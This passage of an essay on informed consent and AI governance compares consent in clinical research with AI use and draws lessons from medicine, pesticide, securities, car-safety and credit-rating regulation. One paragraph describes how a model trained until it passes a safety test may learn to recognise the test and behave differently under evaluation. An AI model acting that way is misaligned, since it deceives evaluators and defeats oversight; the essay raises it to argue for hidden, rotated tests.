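Researchers usually explain a study in person or in writing and answer questions, so their participants should understand more than people who click through a software agreement, but many still miss important points. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined the results of earlier studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time, and 67% understood its risks and side effects, but only 55% could name at least one risk. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap between the last two is only suggestive, but it may mean that people recognise a risk on a questionnaire more easily than they remember one.

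*The reality of informed consent* (2021), another review, concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of their consent. Patients find random allocation especially confusing. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, several patients thought a clinical assessment of their needs had determined their group, even though patients and members of the public had helped design the trial's materials.

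*Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* reported better results in research on diabetes in pregnancy, where all the participants understood random allocation and knew that taking part was voluntary. But Tam and colleagues found that understanding had not improved in 30 years, so redesigning a form may not improve understanding.

Medical trials that involve AI often leave out basic information. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent documents of 114 such trials:

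| What the documents contained | Share of 114 trials |
|---|---|
| No disclosure of the type of AI or its use | 58% |
| No mention of any risks | 18% |
| No mention of ethics review | 14% |
| No information on what happens to data after withdrawal | 45% |
| Text that was both short and readable | 14% |

The 58% figure probably matters less than it seems, because it includes the type of AI. Few patients would change their decision if they knew that a system uses deep learning rather than another kind of machine learning, but they might if they knew that it chooses their treatment and that no doctor checks the choice. The AI method was missing from the public trial registry in only 30% of cases, so researchers had often written the information down but not given it to participants.

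The readability result is worse than it looks, because Su and colleagues counted a document as readable if it required roughly the lowest college reading level or below, while the American Medical Association recommends middle-school language for explaining treatment. But some hospitals may have used better versions than those in the registry, or explained the trial aloud. The researchers did not test what participants understood, and an ethics review may have taken place even if the document doesn't mention one.

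### Three people and five elements

| | Adult using a chatbot | Employee told to use an AI agent | Patient whose clinician uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Usually present | Usually present | Illness may reduce it |
| Disclosure | The developer provides general information | The employer may have better information but not share it | The clinician can relate the risks to her case |
| Understanding | Usually nobody checks | Training can check it | The clinician can check by talking to her |
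| Voluntariness | She can use something else | She may lose her job if she refuses | She can refuse some tools but not others |
| Authorisation | Her own use and data | Only what the employer leaves to her | Her own treatment |

An adult's main difficulty is understanding what she is agreeing to. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, suggest that developers can learn from medical consent, but note that it depends on a relationship between doctor and patient. A doctor can notice that a patient looks confused and explain again. A chatbot company could similarly check a user's understanding by asking a question before she turns on a risky feature. Before giving an agent access to her bank account, for example, she might have to say who would bear the loss if it paid the wrong person. This check would be absurd for a recipe request,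 but reasonable when a mistake could empty her account.

An employee's consent may not be voluntary. The Belmont commission warned about pressure from people in authority, especially when they can punish a refusal. If an employee can't say no without risking her job, her signature shows that she received an instruction, not that she authorised the risk. Employers can still require staff to use particular tools, as they do with other software, but they can't justify an unsafe tool by saying staff agreed to it. The employer should test the agent, train staff to use it, and accept responsibility for mistakes that staff had no realistic chance of catching.

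She can still give real consent to something optional. Her employer might offer to let the agent read her private calendar so it can schedule meetings around school pick-ups. Her agreement would count as consent if she could decline without a penalty and her manager couldn't see who declined.

Patients have a choice about some AI systems but not others. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) contrasts a chatbot that screens a patient for depression with an automatic warning that she may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She can refuse to talk to the chatbot and see a person instead. The sepsis warning is built into the hospital's records system, and usually neither she nor her doctor can opt out of it.

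Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) make a similar distinction in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare*. They argue that after a hospital has assessed a system's risks, it should let patients who will deal with the system directly accept or refuse it. For example, patients could ask for a human clinician instead of Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would explain surgery to them. A hospital could introduce a system that patients never deal with, such as one for administration, without asking each of them.

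Direct contact is a convenient test but not always a good one. A patient never sees the model that reads her scan, yet she may care about it much more than about a chatbot that books her appointments. A better test is whether the hospital can offer a reasonable alternative and whether the use of AI carries a risk that matters to her. If a radiologist could read the scan instead and the difference is significant, *Montgomery* suggests that her doctor should discuss that option. If there is no alternative, the hospital can still tell her about the system. More than 80% of respondents to a US survey that Su and colleagues cite wanted to know whenever AI played a part in their care. Telling patients is a way to respect them, but the hospital shouldn't call it consent if they can't refuse.

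### What can clicking "I agree" authorise?

Faden and Beauchamp use "informed consent" to mean either a real authorisation by someone who understands the proposal, or consent that satisfies an institution's rules, whether or not the person understood it. Clicking "I agree" may create a legal agreement, but it is weak evidence of a real authorisation. For example, the students who agreed to give up their first-born child for access to an imaginary social network did not really authorise this.

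A click can reasonably authorise what most people would expect from the service. Someone who signs up for a chatbot knows that the company has to process her messages to answer them. She may not expect the company to sell them, or to let an agent send emails in her name. The more surprising or harmful the use, the more the company should do to make sure she knows about it.

Some people deliberately skip the terms of service because they trust the company. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can authorise a doctor to make all the decisions, so a user can also give broad permission without learning every detail. But she must know that she is doing this, and her permission has limits. For example, a traveller who lets an agent choose her hotel hasn't agreed to let him sell her passport details.

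The user's choice must also be free. Spector-Bagdady and London criticise "front-door consent", in which a patient must accept a long form or go without care at the clinic. A person who can easily switch to another chatbot is freer than that patient, but a student whose school requires a particular product may not be.

A company could ask for separate permission when the user reaches an important decision, such as letting an agent spend money or share medical records. It should limit these requests to uses that are unexpected or hard to reverse, because people who see twenty prompts a day will click through them without reading. It should also ask again when a new version of the model can do something substantially different, such as sending emails when the user only agreed to have them drafted.

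A user who clicks "I agree" can accept risks to herself, but not to other people. She can share her own medical history with a chatbot, but uploading a friend's puts the friend's privacy at risk. Similarly, an AI company's customers can't consent on behalf of a hospital that one of them might use the system to attack.

### When can children consent?

Faden and Beauchamp describe a 19-year-old who gives her twin sister a kidney after careful discussion with doctors and friends. She fully understands the decision, so her consent is real, but it has no legal effect because her state requires people to be 21 to consent to surgery. Consent can also be legally effective without being real, as when a person over the legal age clicks through something she doesn't understand.

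An age limit is a rough substitute for judging each person's abilities. It is still useful for AI products because a company can't interview millions of teenagers to see who understands emotional dependence. The limit could depend on the risk. A 14-year-old may be able to decide whether to use a homework tool with no lasting memory, but unable to judge how a companion chatbot might affect her over several years.

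The Belmont Report recommends that when a child's capacity to consent is limited, researchers ask permission from someone likely to act in her interests, but also give her as much choice as she can handle. They should respect her objection unless the study offers a treatment she can't get elsewhere. A parent's permission should therefore not settle whether a child uses a school chatbot if she finds it upsetting.

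The commission also wanted the person who gives permission to be able to watch the research and withdraw the subject. For a young child's chatbot, this could mean letting a parent review conversations and close the account. An older teenager might need more privacy, especially if she is asking about a problem at home. For her, an alert about serious danger might be better than a full transcript.

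### Ethics review comes before consent

Medical researchers can't justify a dangerous experiment just by finding willing volunteers. Only the first principle of the Nuremberg Code is about getting consent. Most of the others limit what researchers may do even if the subject agrees. The experiment must be likely to produce useful results that researchers can't get another way, its risks must not exceed the importance of the problem, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop it. The code rules out experiments that researchers expect to cause death or disabling injury, with a possible exception when the doctors are also subjects.

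A modern review committee examines the evidence, judges whether the risks are justified, and checks what participants will be told before they decide. Participants are asked for consent only after this review, and they can still withdraw later. Allen and colleagues propose a version of this for medical AI. They would reject a system with little or no scientific justification, and require committee approval for one that departs moderately or significantly from normal care. Patients would get a choice only about systems that passed these checks.

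Spector-Bagdady and London explain why the order matters. If a hospital has good reason to think a diagnostic tool is faulty, asking patients to accept it won't fix the problem. Most patients can't judge whether a validation study was large enough or included people like them, so a consent form would only move responsibility for a bad purchase from the hospital to its patients.

Someone might object that competent adults should be free to accept poor odds. This objection is weaker in research, where participants often take risks for the benefit of future patients and depend on researchers to judge the evidence, than it is for an adult who wants a chatbot for her own purposes. Research ethics therefore gives good reason to keep a poorly tested triage system out of a hospital, but much less reason to keep a chatbot from an adult who understands its faults and mainly risks harming herself.

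### The case for a right to try

Demand for experimental drugs is a hard test of this order, because a dying patient may have little to lose. Abigail Burroughs, an American student with cancer, died in 2001 after failing to get an experimental drug that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed the first small safety trials but were not yet approved for sale.

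A panel of judges sided with the group in 2006. The full appeals court reversed that decision eight to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), finding no such right in American history and tradition. The dissenting judges thought a person's right to try to save her own life was fundamental. Because the ruling was about the Constitution, Congress could still give patients this choice by law.

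The US Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with a life-threatening condition ask a company for an experimental drug if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. Neither the FDA nor an ethics committee has to approve the request. But the law still requires some testing before patients can choose, because the drug must have completed its first safety trial. Patients must also give written informed consent, and the company can refuse.

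Few people seem to have used the Act. The FDA's yearly summaries list only a handful of drugs that companies supplied under it. An older route, expanded access, does require the FDA's permission, but the US Government Accountability Office found that the agency allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 requests between 2012 and 2015. The FDA's permission was therefore seldom the main obstacle. Companies may decline to supply a drug because they have too little of it, or because they fear that a bad result will hurt their chances of approval.

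The argument for a right to try carries over to some uses of AI. A patient with a rare disease, for example, might want an unreleased model to search for treatments her doctors have missed. She has a lot to gain, and a wrong suggestion would mainly affect her. But unlike an experimental drug, which affects only the person who takes it, the model might also help someone else attack a hospital. The developer could run the search for her, under a doctor's supervision, without giving her or anyone else general access to the model.

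### Is releasing a model an experiment on the public?

Some critics argue that a developer runs an experiment on society whenever it releases a powerful model, because nobody knows all the effects in advance. If this were medical research, people would have a right to refuse. The critics are partly right, because pre-release tests can't show how millions of people will use a companion chatbot over five years, and some of the effects will become known only after release.

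The Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. A new medical procedure isn't research just because it is untested. By this definition, selling a chatbot is not research, but giving half of its users a more affectionate version to study whether they become dependent would be, and the company should first get an ethics review and their consent. The report deliberately leaves open how to treat "social experimentation", so it doesn't settle whether an ordinary release requires consent.

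Requiring everyone's consent to a release would also give each person a veto. One objector could keep a useful medical model from millions of patients, and any new kind of car or power station would face the same problem. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts that new technologies are social experiments but does not require every individual's consent. He asks, among other things, whether the people introducing a technology contain its risks, expand its use gradually, monitor its effects and remain able to stop.

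A developer could decide in advance what results would make it withdraw a companion chatbot, then release it first to a few thousand adults and follow their wellbeing for several months. A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw the model this way, because it can't recall the copies.

### Can a community speak for bystanders?

Bystanders can't consent one by one, but medicine has dealt with a similar problem. Since 1996, US rules have allowed some emergency research on people too ill to consent, such as unconscious accident victims. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also show that they could not practicably do the study using only patients who consent.

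Before starting, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the research will take place and from which the patients will come, and must publicise the plans and risks. They must also publicise the results afterwards. An ethics committee still decides whether to approve the study. The community advises the committee but doesn't vote, and its members can't consent for one another.

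Public notice reaches only some members of a community. In a trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme in the 2000s, people could opt out by wearing a special bracelet. This protected only those who had heard about the trial, thought a serious accident likely enough to get a bracelet, and remembered to wear it.

Consultation would work best for AI systems with local effects. If a city wanted a model to decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first, it could hold meetings in neighbourhoods with slow response times and ask disability groups which mistakes worried them most. Residents might point out that the model would work badly for callers with strong accents, a problem that a test on clear recordings could miss. The city could then change the system or decide not to use it.

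Bystanders are harder to consult when a model can break into computers, because almost anyone could be harmed. Emergency research is also justified partly by the prospect that its subjects will benefit directly, and most of these bystanders have no such prospect. A developer or government agency could still ask hospitals, small software firms and patients' groups which harms they fear and how much delay they would accept, without telling them how to carry out an attack. Their answers could improve a decision about access and make it more legitimate, but someone with public authority would still have to make that decision and be accountable for it.

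## How do other fields combine limits on access with information?

Most fields that deal with dangerous products set a minimum standard that every product must meet, restrict a few products to people who qualify, and tell buyers about the remaining risks. The closest guide for AI is car safety, where the law sets a minimum standard and published ratings compare the cars that meet it. Credit ratings are a warning because, after regulators wrote them into law, companies had a reason to pay for a good rating even if investors learned nothing from it.

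### Medicines

In 1937, a US company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as a syrup, killing more than 100 people. The law had not required safety tests, so Congress changed it the next year. Since 1962, companies have also had to show that a new medicine works before they can sell it.

When the FDA approves a medicine, it also decides how patients can get it. They can buy it over the counter if they can recognise their condition and use the medicine safely by following the label, but they need a prescription if safe use requires a doctor's supervision. A few medicines have tighter limits. Isotretinoin, an acne treatment, can cause severe birth defects, so doctors, pharmacies and patients must enrol in a safety programme, and patients who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests. Even the most restricted medicines come with written warnings.

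A company that wants to sell a prescription medicine over the counter may have to test whether ordinary people understand the label and can tell if the medicine suits them. In 2007, the FDA's advisers opposed over-the-counter sales of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, because too many people in the studies misjudged whether it suited them. Similarly, before relying on a notice to protect users of a companion chatbot, an AI developer could test whether users understand the notice and act on it.

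Approval doesn't catch every danger. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 had needed a safety alert, a serious new warning or withdrawal from the market. Only three were withdrawals, so approval may have kept out the worst products, but doctors and patients still needed new information for years. Requiring approval can also keep useful medicines from patients. Fewer new medicines reached American patients after the 1962 law, though economists disagree about how much of the fall the law caused and how many of the missing medicines would have worked.

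A medicine has fixed ingredients and its maker seeks approval to treat particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no set list of uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. The FDA aims to review an ordinary application in about ten months. If AI reviews took as long, a developer that produced a new version every two months would have five versions waiting. Ten months is also longer than the best closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking.

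Requiring prescriptions also protects patients better than it protects bystanders. Overusing antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread to people who never took the drugs, yet the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that at least 28% of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals are unnecessary. A doctor wants to help the patient in the room, who may be asking for the drug. Someone who approved access to AI models on behalf of paying clients could face the same pressure.

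### Pesticides for trained users

US law reserves some pesticides for people with training. The general public can't buy or use these "restricted use" products, which could otherwise injure the person applying them, harm bystanders or damage the environment, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report*. A farmer or pest controller must be certified or work under the direct supervision of someone who is.

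The EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) sets the national minimum standards for certifying pesticide applicators. Certificate holders must be at least 18 and renew at least every five years. Farmers can qualify through training or a written exam. Riskier jobs, such as spraying from aircraft or fumigating soil, have separate categories. An uncertified worker needs safety training and a way to contact the supervisor immediately. States issue most of the certificates, and about a million people hold one, according to AAPCO (2025), the association of state pesticide officials.

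The EPA expected its 2017 changes to cost $31.3 million a year and to save between $13.2 million and $24.3 million by preventing acute poisonings. Those savings are less than the cost, so the case for the changes depends on benefits that the EPA could not price, namely fewer unreported poisonings and any reduction in long-term illnesses such as cancer and Parkinson's disease.

The number of injuries certification prevents is hard to measure, because national standards date from 1974 and no similar group of untrained people legally uses the same products. A change to the labels on insect foggers, which anyone can buy, gives some idea of what information achieves alone. After a report linked these "bug bombs" to illness, the EPA required clearer labels, with pictures, on foggers made after September 2012.

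*Acute Illnesses and Injuries Related to Total Release Foggers* (Liu, Alarcon and colleagues, 2018) compared illness rates in ten states before and after the change. The adjusted rate in 2014 and 2015 was 9% lower than before, but the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from a 19% fall to a 2% rise. Illnesses from using too many foggers fell by 57%, while those from failing to leave the building rose by 39%. Many of the people who failed to leave had left the treated room but stayed in the house.

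Some shops may still have been selling foggers with old labels, so the results are preliminary. They suggest that a label can help people avoid a simple mistake, such as using three cans instead of one, but may not get a family to leave home for hours. Liu and colleagues also propose redesigning the foggers so they can't go off unexpectedly. An AI developer can similarly warn users about an agent's mistakes or prevent the agent from spending money without approval.

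Restricting sales to consumers doesn't always protect bystanders either. From 2008, the EPA limited consumer sales of the strongest rat poisons, partly to protect wildlife. In *Anticoagulant rodenticide exposure and toxicosis in bald eagles*, Niedringhaus, Nemeth and colleagues (2021) examined 303 eagles found dead between 2014 and 2018. They tested 133 for rat poison and found it in 109, or 82%, although it had killed only 12 of the 303.

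These figures can't show whether the limits helped, because there was no comparable group from before the limits and nobody knows how the eagles were exposed to the poison. But pest controllers and farmers could still use the products, and even a trained person who follows the rules may cause harm if ordinary use is the source of the danger.

Certification has a clear advantage over the way officials chose trusted partners for AI models in 2026, because anyone can find out how to qualify. A small software firm could prepare for a published test, as farmers do for pesticide certification. However, pesticide training mainly prevents accidents, and a criminal hacker might do very well in an exam on hacking. Access to a model that can write exploits should depend more on who the applicants are, why they need it and whether they can protect it from theft. Theft is a greater concern with models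 than with pesticides because a thief can copy a stolen model as often as he likes.

### Investments, disclosure and wealth

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must publish its finances and the main risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks the disclosure but doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment, so a company can legally sell shares in a gold mine with no realistic chance of profit if it describes the mine honestly.

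Some states went further. Kansas began reviewing investments in 1911, and other states later refused offerings they considered unfair or too risky. In 1980, Massachusetts barred the public sale of Apple's first shares because it thought the price was too high. One decision that looks foolish in hindsight doesn't show that such reviews were harmful, since the worthless companies they kept out are mostly forgotten. In 1996, Congress stopped states from judging the merits of shares listed on the main national exchanges.

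Economists have argued for decades about whether the federal rules helped investors. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) recounts George Stigler's 1964 finding that returns on registered and unregistered shares differed very little. Carol Simon later found that returns on new shares varied less after the 1933 Act. If she is right, disclosure may have helped investors avoid large mistakes even if it didn't raise their average return on the main exchange.

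Companies can avoid most of these disclosure duties by selling privately, largely to "accredited" investors. A person usually qualifies with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or wealth above $1 million, excluding their main home. Since 2020, people with certain financial licences have also qualified. The idea is that these investors can protect themselves or afford to lose the money.

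Wealth is a poor measure of understanding. A wealth test may let a retired dentist with $1.2 million in savings invest in a biotechnology firm he knows nothing about, and exclude a biologist earning $90,000 who understands the firm's research. The SEC also didn't raise the $200,000 and $1 million limits with inflation after setting them in 1982, so the share of households that qualified rose from about 2% in 1983 to more than 18% in 2022. A fixed threshold for AI models could become outdated much faster.

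Wealth is even less relevant to deciding who should get access to a model that can attack computers. A rich investor who makes a mistake loses mostly her own money, but a large bank that fails to protect such a model may expose thousands of other organisations to attack. Choosing trusted partners from among a developer's biggest customers has the same weakness as the accredited-investor rule, and strangers bear much of the loss when a partner fails.

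### Car safety standards and star ratings

Every new car sold in the United States must meet federal standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. The manufacturer certifies that the car complies and can sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests a sample of cars and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, and that approval is valid in every member country.

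Both systems combine this minimum with ratings. NHTSA and the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP award up to five stars, so buyers can choose better protection than the law requires. Buyers don't have to understand crash engineering, and those who never check the ratings still get seat belts and airbags.

NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts responsible for more than half. The estimate includes technology that manufacturers introduced before the law required it, so only part of the total is due to the standards. Ratings can also change what manufacturers sell. In 1997, Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100, an ageing small car, a single star. Sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it.

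Manufacturers sometimes improve only what testers measure. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began crashing the driver's side of cars into a narrow barrier. Four years later, it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one would have earned that rating for the passenger side. The institute then began rating both sides, and manufacturers improved the passenger side.

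An AI version of this arrangement would set minimum safeguards for every widely available model and publish ratings for qualities that matter more to some users than to others, such as accuracy or privacy.

The main difficulty is deciding what the minimum should be. Car regulators can study millions of accidents and know roughly how a human body responds to a crash. Evaluators have much less evidence about which test results predict harm from AI, and AI may have no single safeguard as useful as the seat belt. A car crash also rarely injures more than a few people, whereas a model could help one person attack many hospitals.

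### How credit ratings became legal conditions

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the most familiar scale, AAA is the best grade, and anything below BBB− counts as speculative. John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909 to help investors choose. At first, investors could ignore any rating they thought was wrong.

This changed in the 1930s. Partnoy describes how, in 1931, the regulator of national banks let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but made them write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds. In 1936, the regulator barred banks from buying speculative bonds and told them to use the rating manuals to identify these. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. Until then, the agencies had rated bonds only after companies issued them, but now companies had a strong reason to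 get a rating first.

In 1975, the SEC created a category of officially recognised rating agencies. According to the economist Lawrence White, only three agencies were in it by the end of 2000. He told the Senate in 2009 that regulators had given the agencies' judgements "the force of law".

Partnoy calls the resulting privilege a "regulatory licence". He illustrates it with an imaginary company that grades meat. As long as shoppers are free to ignore the grades, the company has to be accurate or lose its customers. If the government then allows shops to sell only meat with a top grade from an approved company, an approved company can give top grades to meat full of fat and filler, because shops need the grade whether or not shoppers believe it. Its reputation with shoppers matters less, and keeping the government's approval matters more. The few approved companies can also raise their prices,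 since newcomers can't compete with them.

The same thing can happen with bonds. Suppose the information in a rating is worth $50,000 to a company borrowing money, because it reassures investors. The rating also lets banks buy the company's bonds, which saves it another $500,000 in interest. If the information became worthless, the company would still pay up to $500,000 for the rating.

The law professor Claire Hill defended the agencies in 2004, arguing that they informed investors well. Lower-rated borrowers do default more often, but Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, replies that anyone could produce ratings that match defaults by following market prices and the news. That reply may be too dismissive, since a small investor might still find a simple grade useful. But it explains how an agency could keep making money after professional investors had found better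 information elsewhere.

### The failures of 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks combined thousands of risky home loans into securities, and credit rating agencies rated many of these securities AAA. When house prices fell, many of the loans defaulted at around the same time. Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to figures from the head of the official inquiry in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

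The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk". It also found, as Partnoy notes, that the law had required some investors to use the ratings.

Regulation was one of several causes. The banks selling the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The agencies' models also underestimated how many loans could fail at once. Without the legal rules, the agencies might still have made the same mistakes, but fewer investors would have had to act on them.

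The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their rules with other standards. The SEC (2013) removed ratings from several rules, and its *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023) removed them from another a decade later.

Partnoy found that many references to credit ratings survived. Some federal highway loans still required good ratings from two agencies. The Act didn't cover state law, and cities, universities and pension funds had written ratings into their own investment policies. Banking regulators did better because they also explained what banks should do instead. A bank can still read the ratings, but it must investigate a bond itself and take responsibility for the decision.

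### Insurers and private ratings

Ratings also remain important for US life insurers, which the states regulate. An insurer that owns riskier bonds must hold more capital, which is money it keeps available to cover losses. Until 2021, the rules divided bonds into six groups. An insurer with $10 million of bonds needed $39,000 of capital whether they were rated AAA or A−, so it could earn more interest from the riskier bonds without holding extra capital. The new rules have 20 groups, and the same insurer now needs $16,000 for AAA bonds and $102,000 for A− bonds (before an adjustment for how varied its investments are).

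This was a sensible attempt to make the rules match the risk, but it also made a better rating more valuable. In *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (2026), Gschossmann, Li and colleagues found that the insurers facing the largest increases bought more bonds with private ratings, which the public can't see. Such bonds rose from about 5% of life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024.

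Private ratings appear to be more generous. Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter and found that those with private ratings had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower. When they corrected for this difference, about half of the apparent fall in the insurers' risk disappeared.

In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found a similar move towards private ratings but warn against overstating how inflated they are. Privately rated bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar publicly rated ones. Part of that difference compensated investors for holding bonds that were harder to sell, and credit ratings aren't meant to measure how easily a bond sells. But privately rated bonds also defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same rating. The difference in defaults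 was equivalent to about one step on the rating scale across all grades, and about three steps among the safer grades.

State regulators have begun to respond by requiring insurers to submit the reasoning behind each private rating and by adopting a power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. The NAIC, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, describes this as a move from "blind reliance" to "informed reliance". The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reported a delay. KBRA is a rating agency and has an interest in the outcome.

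### What happens to a test when access depends on it

The insurers' response is a warning for AI policy. If a developer must pass a test to sell its model, it will value a pass more than an accurate result and may look for a lenient tester. Verifiers hired by developers under the FRONTIER Act would have something very like a regulatory licence. Even if the government assigned verifiers to developers, a small approved group could still charge too much or become complacent.

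A product can also pass by behaving differently during the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software to detect emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but produced up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. American and European authorities had approved the cars' emissions before sale, so requiring approval was not enough to keep them off the market. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

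Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a developer that keeps training a model until it passes a safety test may accidentally teach it to recognise the test. Evaluators should therefore withhold some tests from the developer, change them regularly and check how the model behaves in real use after release.

A legal pass can also discourage people from checking for themselves. The official responsible for the 1936 bank rule insisted that bank directors still had to judge each investment, but the rule gave them an easy way to avoid doing so. A hospital might likewise assume that a model the government has cleared for hacking risk is good at reading referral letters. Any published clearance should name the risks the testers examined, and hospitals should still have to test the model on their own work.

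Removing ratings from the rules is reasonable for bonds, because professional investors lose their own or their clients' money if they choose badly, and they can compare market prices. Partnoy recommends replacing ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for a risky bond. No market price measures the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital, and the hospital's patients can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the model. Evaluations will therefore sometimes have to affect access, even though this gives developers a reason to manipulate the evaluations.

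### Which arrangement fits AI best?

| Arrangement | Who it mainly protects | What testers or officials examine | Who may use the product | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Patients | Safety and benefit for a stated condition | Anyone, people with a prescription, or enrolled patients, depending on the medicine | Patients get a label, and doctors get more detailed information |
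| Restricted pesticides | Users, bystanders and the environment | The product's hazards and the user's training | Certified users and people they supervise | Users get a label they must obey |
| Securities | Investors | Whether disclosure is complete, and in some states whether the offering is fair | Anyone for public offerings, mostly wealthy people for private ones | Public investors get full disclosure, but private investors may get much less |
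| Cars | Passengers and other road users | Compliance with minimum standards, and performance above them | Licensed drivers | Buyers see star ratings, and regulators receive reports of defects |
| Credit ratings in capital rules | Bank depositors and insurance customers | The borrower's chance of default | Banks and insurers that hold enough capital | Everyone sees public ratings, but mainly the buyer and regulators see private ones |

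The car arrangement fits a general-purpose model best. A car must be reasonably safe for many kinds of journey, but nobody needs official permission for each trip. A minimum standard for AI could similarly require protection against theft, working safeguards and prompt incident reports without listing every permitted use. Ratings could then help a school and a law firm choose different models to suit their needs.

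The American method suits AI models that change often. A developer could certify that each new version met the standard, while a public agency tested some versions and ordered corrections. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, a correction can reach every customer within hours, whereas a car recall depends on owners bringing their cars to a garage.

Open-weight models are easy to copy, which is a reason to use the European method for those with abilities that could cause widespread harm. An independent body should check these models before publication, because a later order to the developer would not affect the copies people already had. Smaller changes to a model without such abilities wouldn't need approval.

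Car standards don't deal well with a model that is dangerous because it works as intended, such as one that writes exploits for a criminal. The pesticide system is more useful here. Applied to models, it could give the public a version with filters and give security staff who met published conditions a version with fewer refusals. Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was similar, but it had no published conditions.

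## Who should advise the organisations and people choosing an AI system?

A good adviser on AI would know both the system and the people who will use it, and would earn nothing from the sale. Hardly anyone meets all three conditions yet. In health care, for example, evaluators with deep access to the models don't know the hospitals, and the people who do rarely have that access. The best arrangement for now is to divide the work. Evaluators can check developers' claims, and professional bodies and independent consultants can help test whether a system suits a particular job.

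### From a general score to a working tool

An AI system that performs well in general can perform badly at a particular site. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alarm made by the records company Epic, which had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, it scored 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it went off in 18% of all stays. Part of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis, but a hospital needs to discover such differences before it relies on an alarm.

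Now suppose a hospital wants a language model to read 20,000 referral letters a year and pick out the 2,000 urgent ones. The model's system card reports good results on reading documents, and the firm selling the finished tool says it finds 98% of urgent letters. The hospital tries the tool on 500 old letters, 50 of them urgent:

| Urgent letters | Tested | Missed | Expected misses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
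| Typed | 35 | 1 (3%) | 40 of 1,400 |
| Handwritten | 15 | 3 (20%) | 120 of 600 |
| All | 50 | 4 (8%) | 160 of 2,000 |

The seller's figure implied 40 misses a year, and the local test suggests four times as many. Fifteen handwritten letters are too few to be sure, since the true miss rate for handwritten letters could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The hospital could test more handwritten letters or have a nurse read every one. If 30% of all letters are handwritten, the nurse would read 6,000 a year, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each.

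Staff also need to know how the tool fails. A nurse who has watched it handle fifty typed letters correctly will be tempted to stop checking, so her training should show her real letters that it misread and give her practice in overruling it.

Monitoring is difficult because about 40 urgent letters a year would still be among the more than 12,000 typed ones that the tool marked routine. A nurse who reread 100 of those each month would find a miss only about once every three months. The hospital should therefore also check the referral letter of every patient whose serious illness it discovers late, and repeat the original test whenever the supplier changes the model.

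A large hospital can do all this, but a rural clinic may have nobody to do it, and a parent is even less able to. A parent deciding whether a companion chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old recovering from an eating disorder can't run several hundred trial conversations, and a rating for teenagers in general isn't specific enough.

### What EU law makes companies tell deployers

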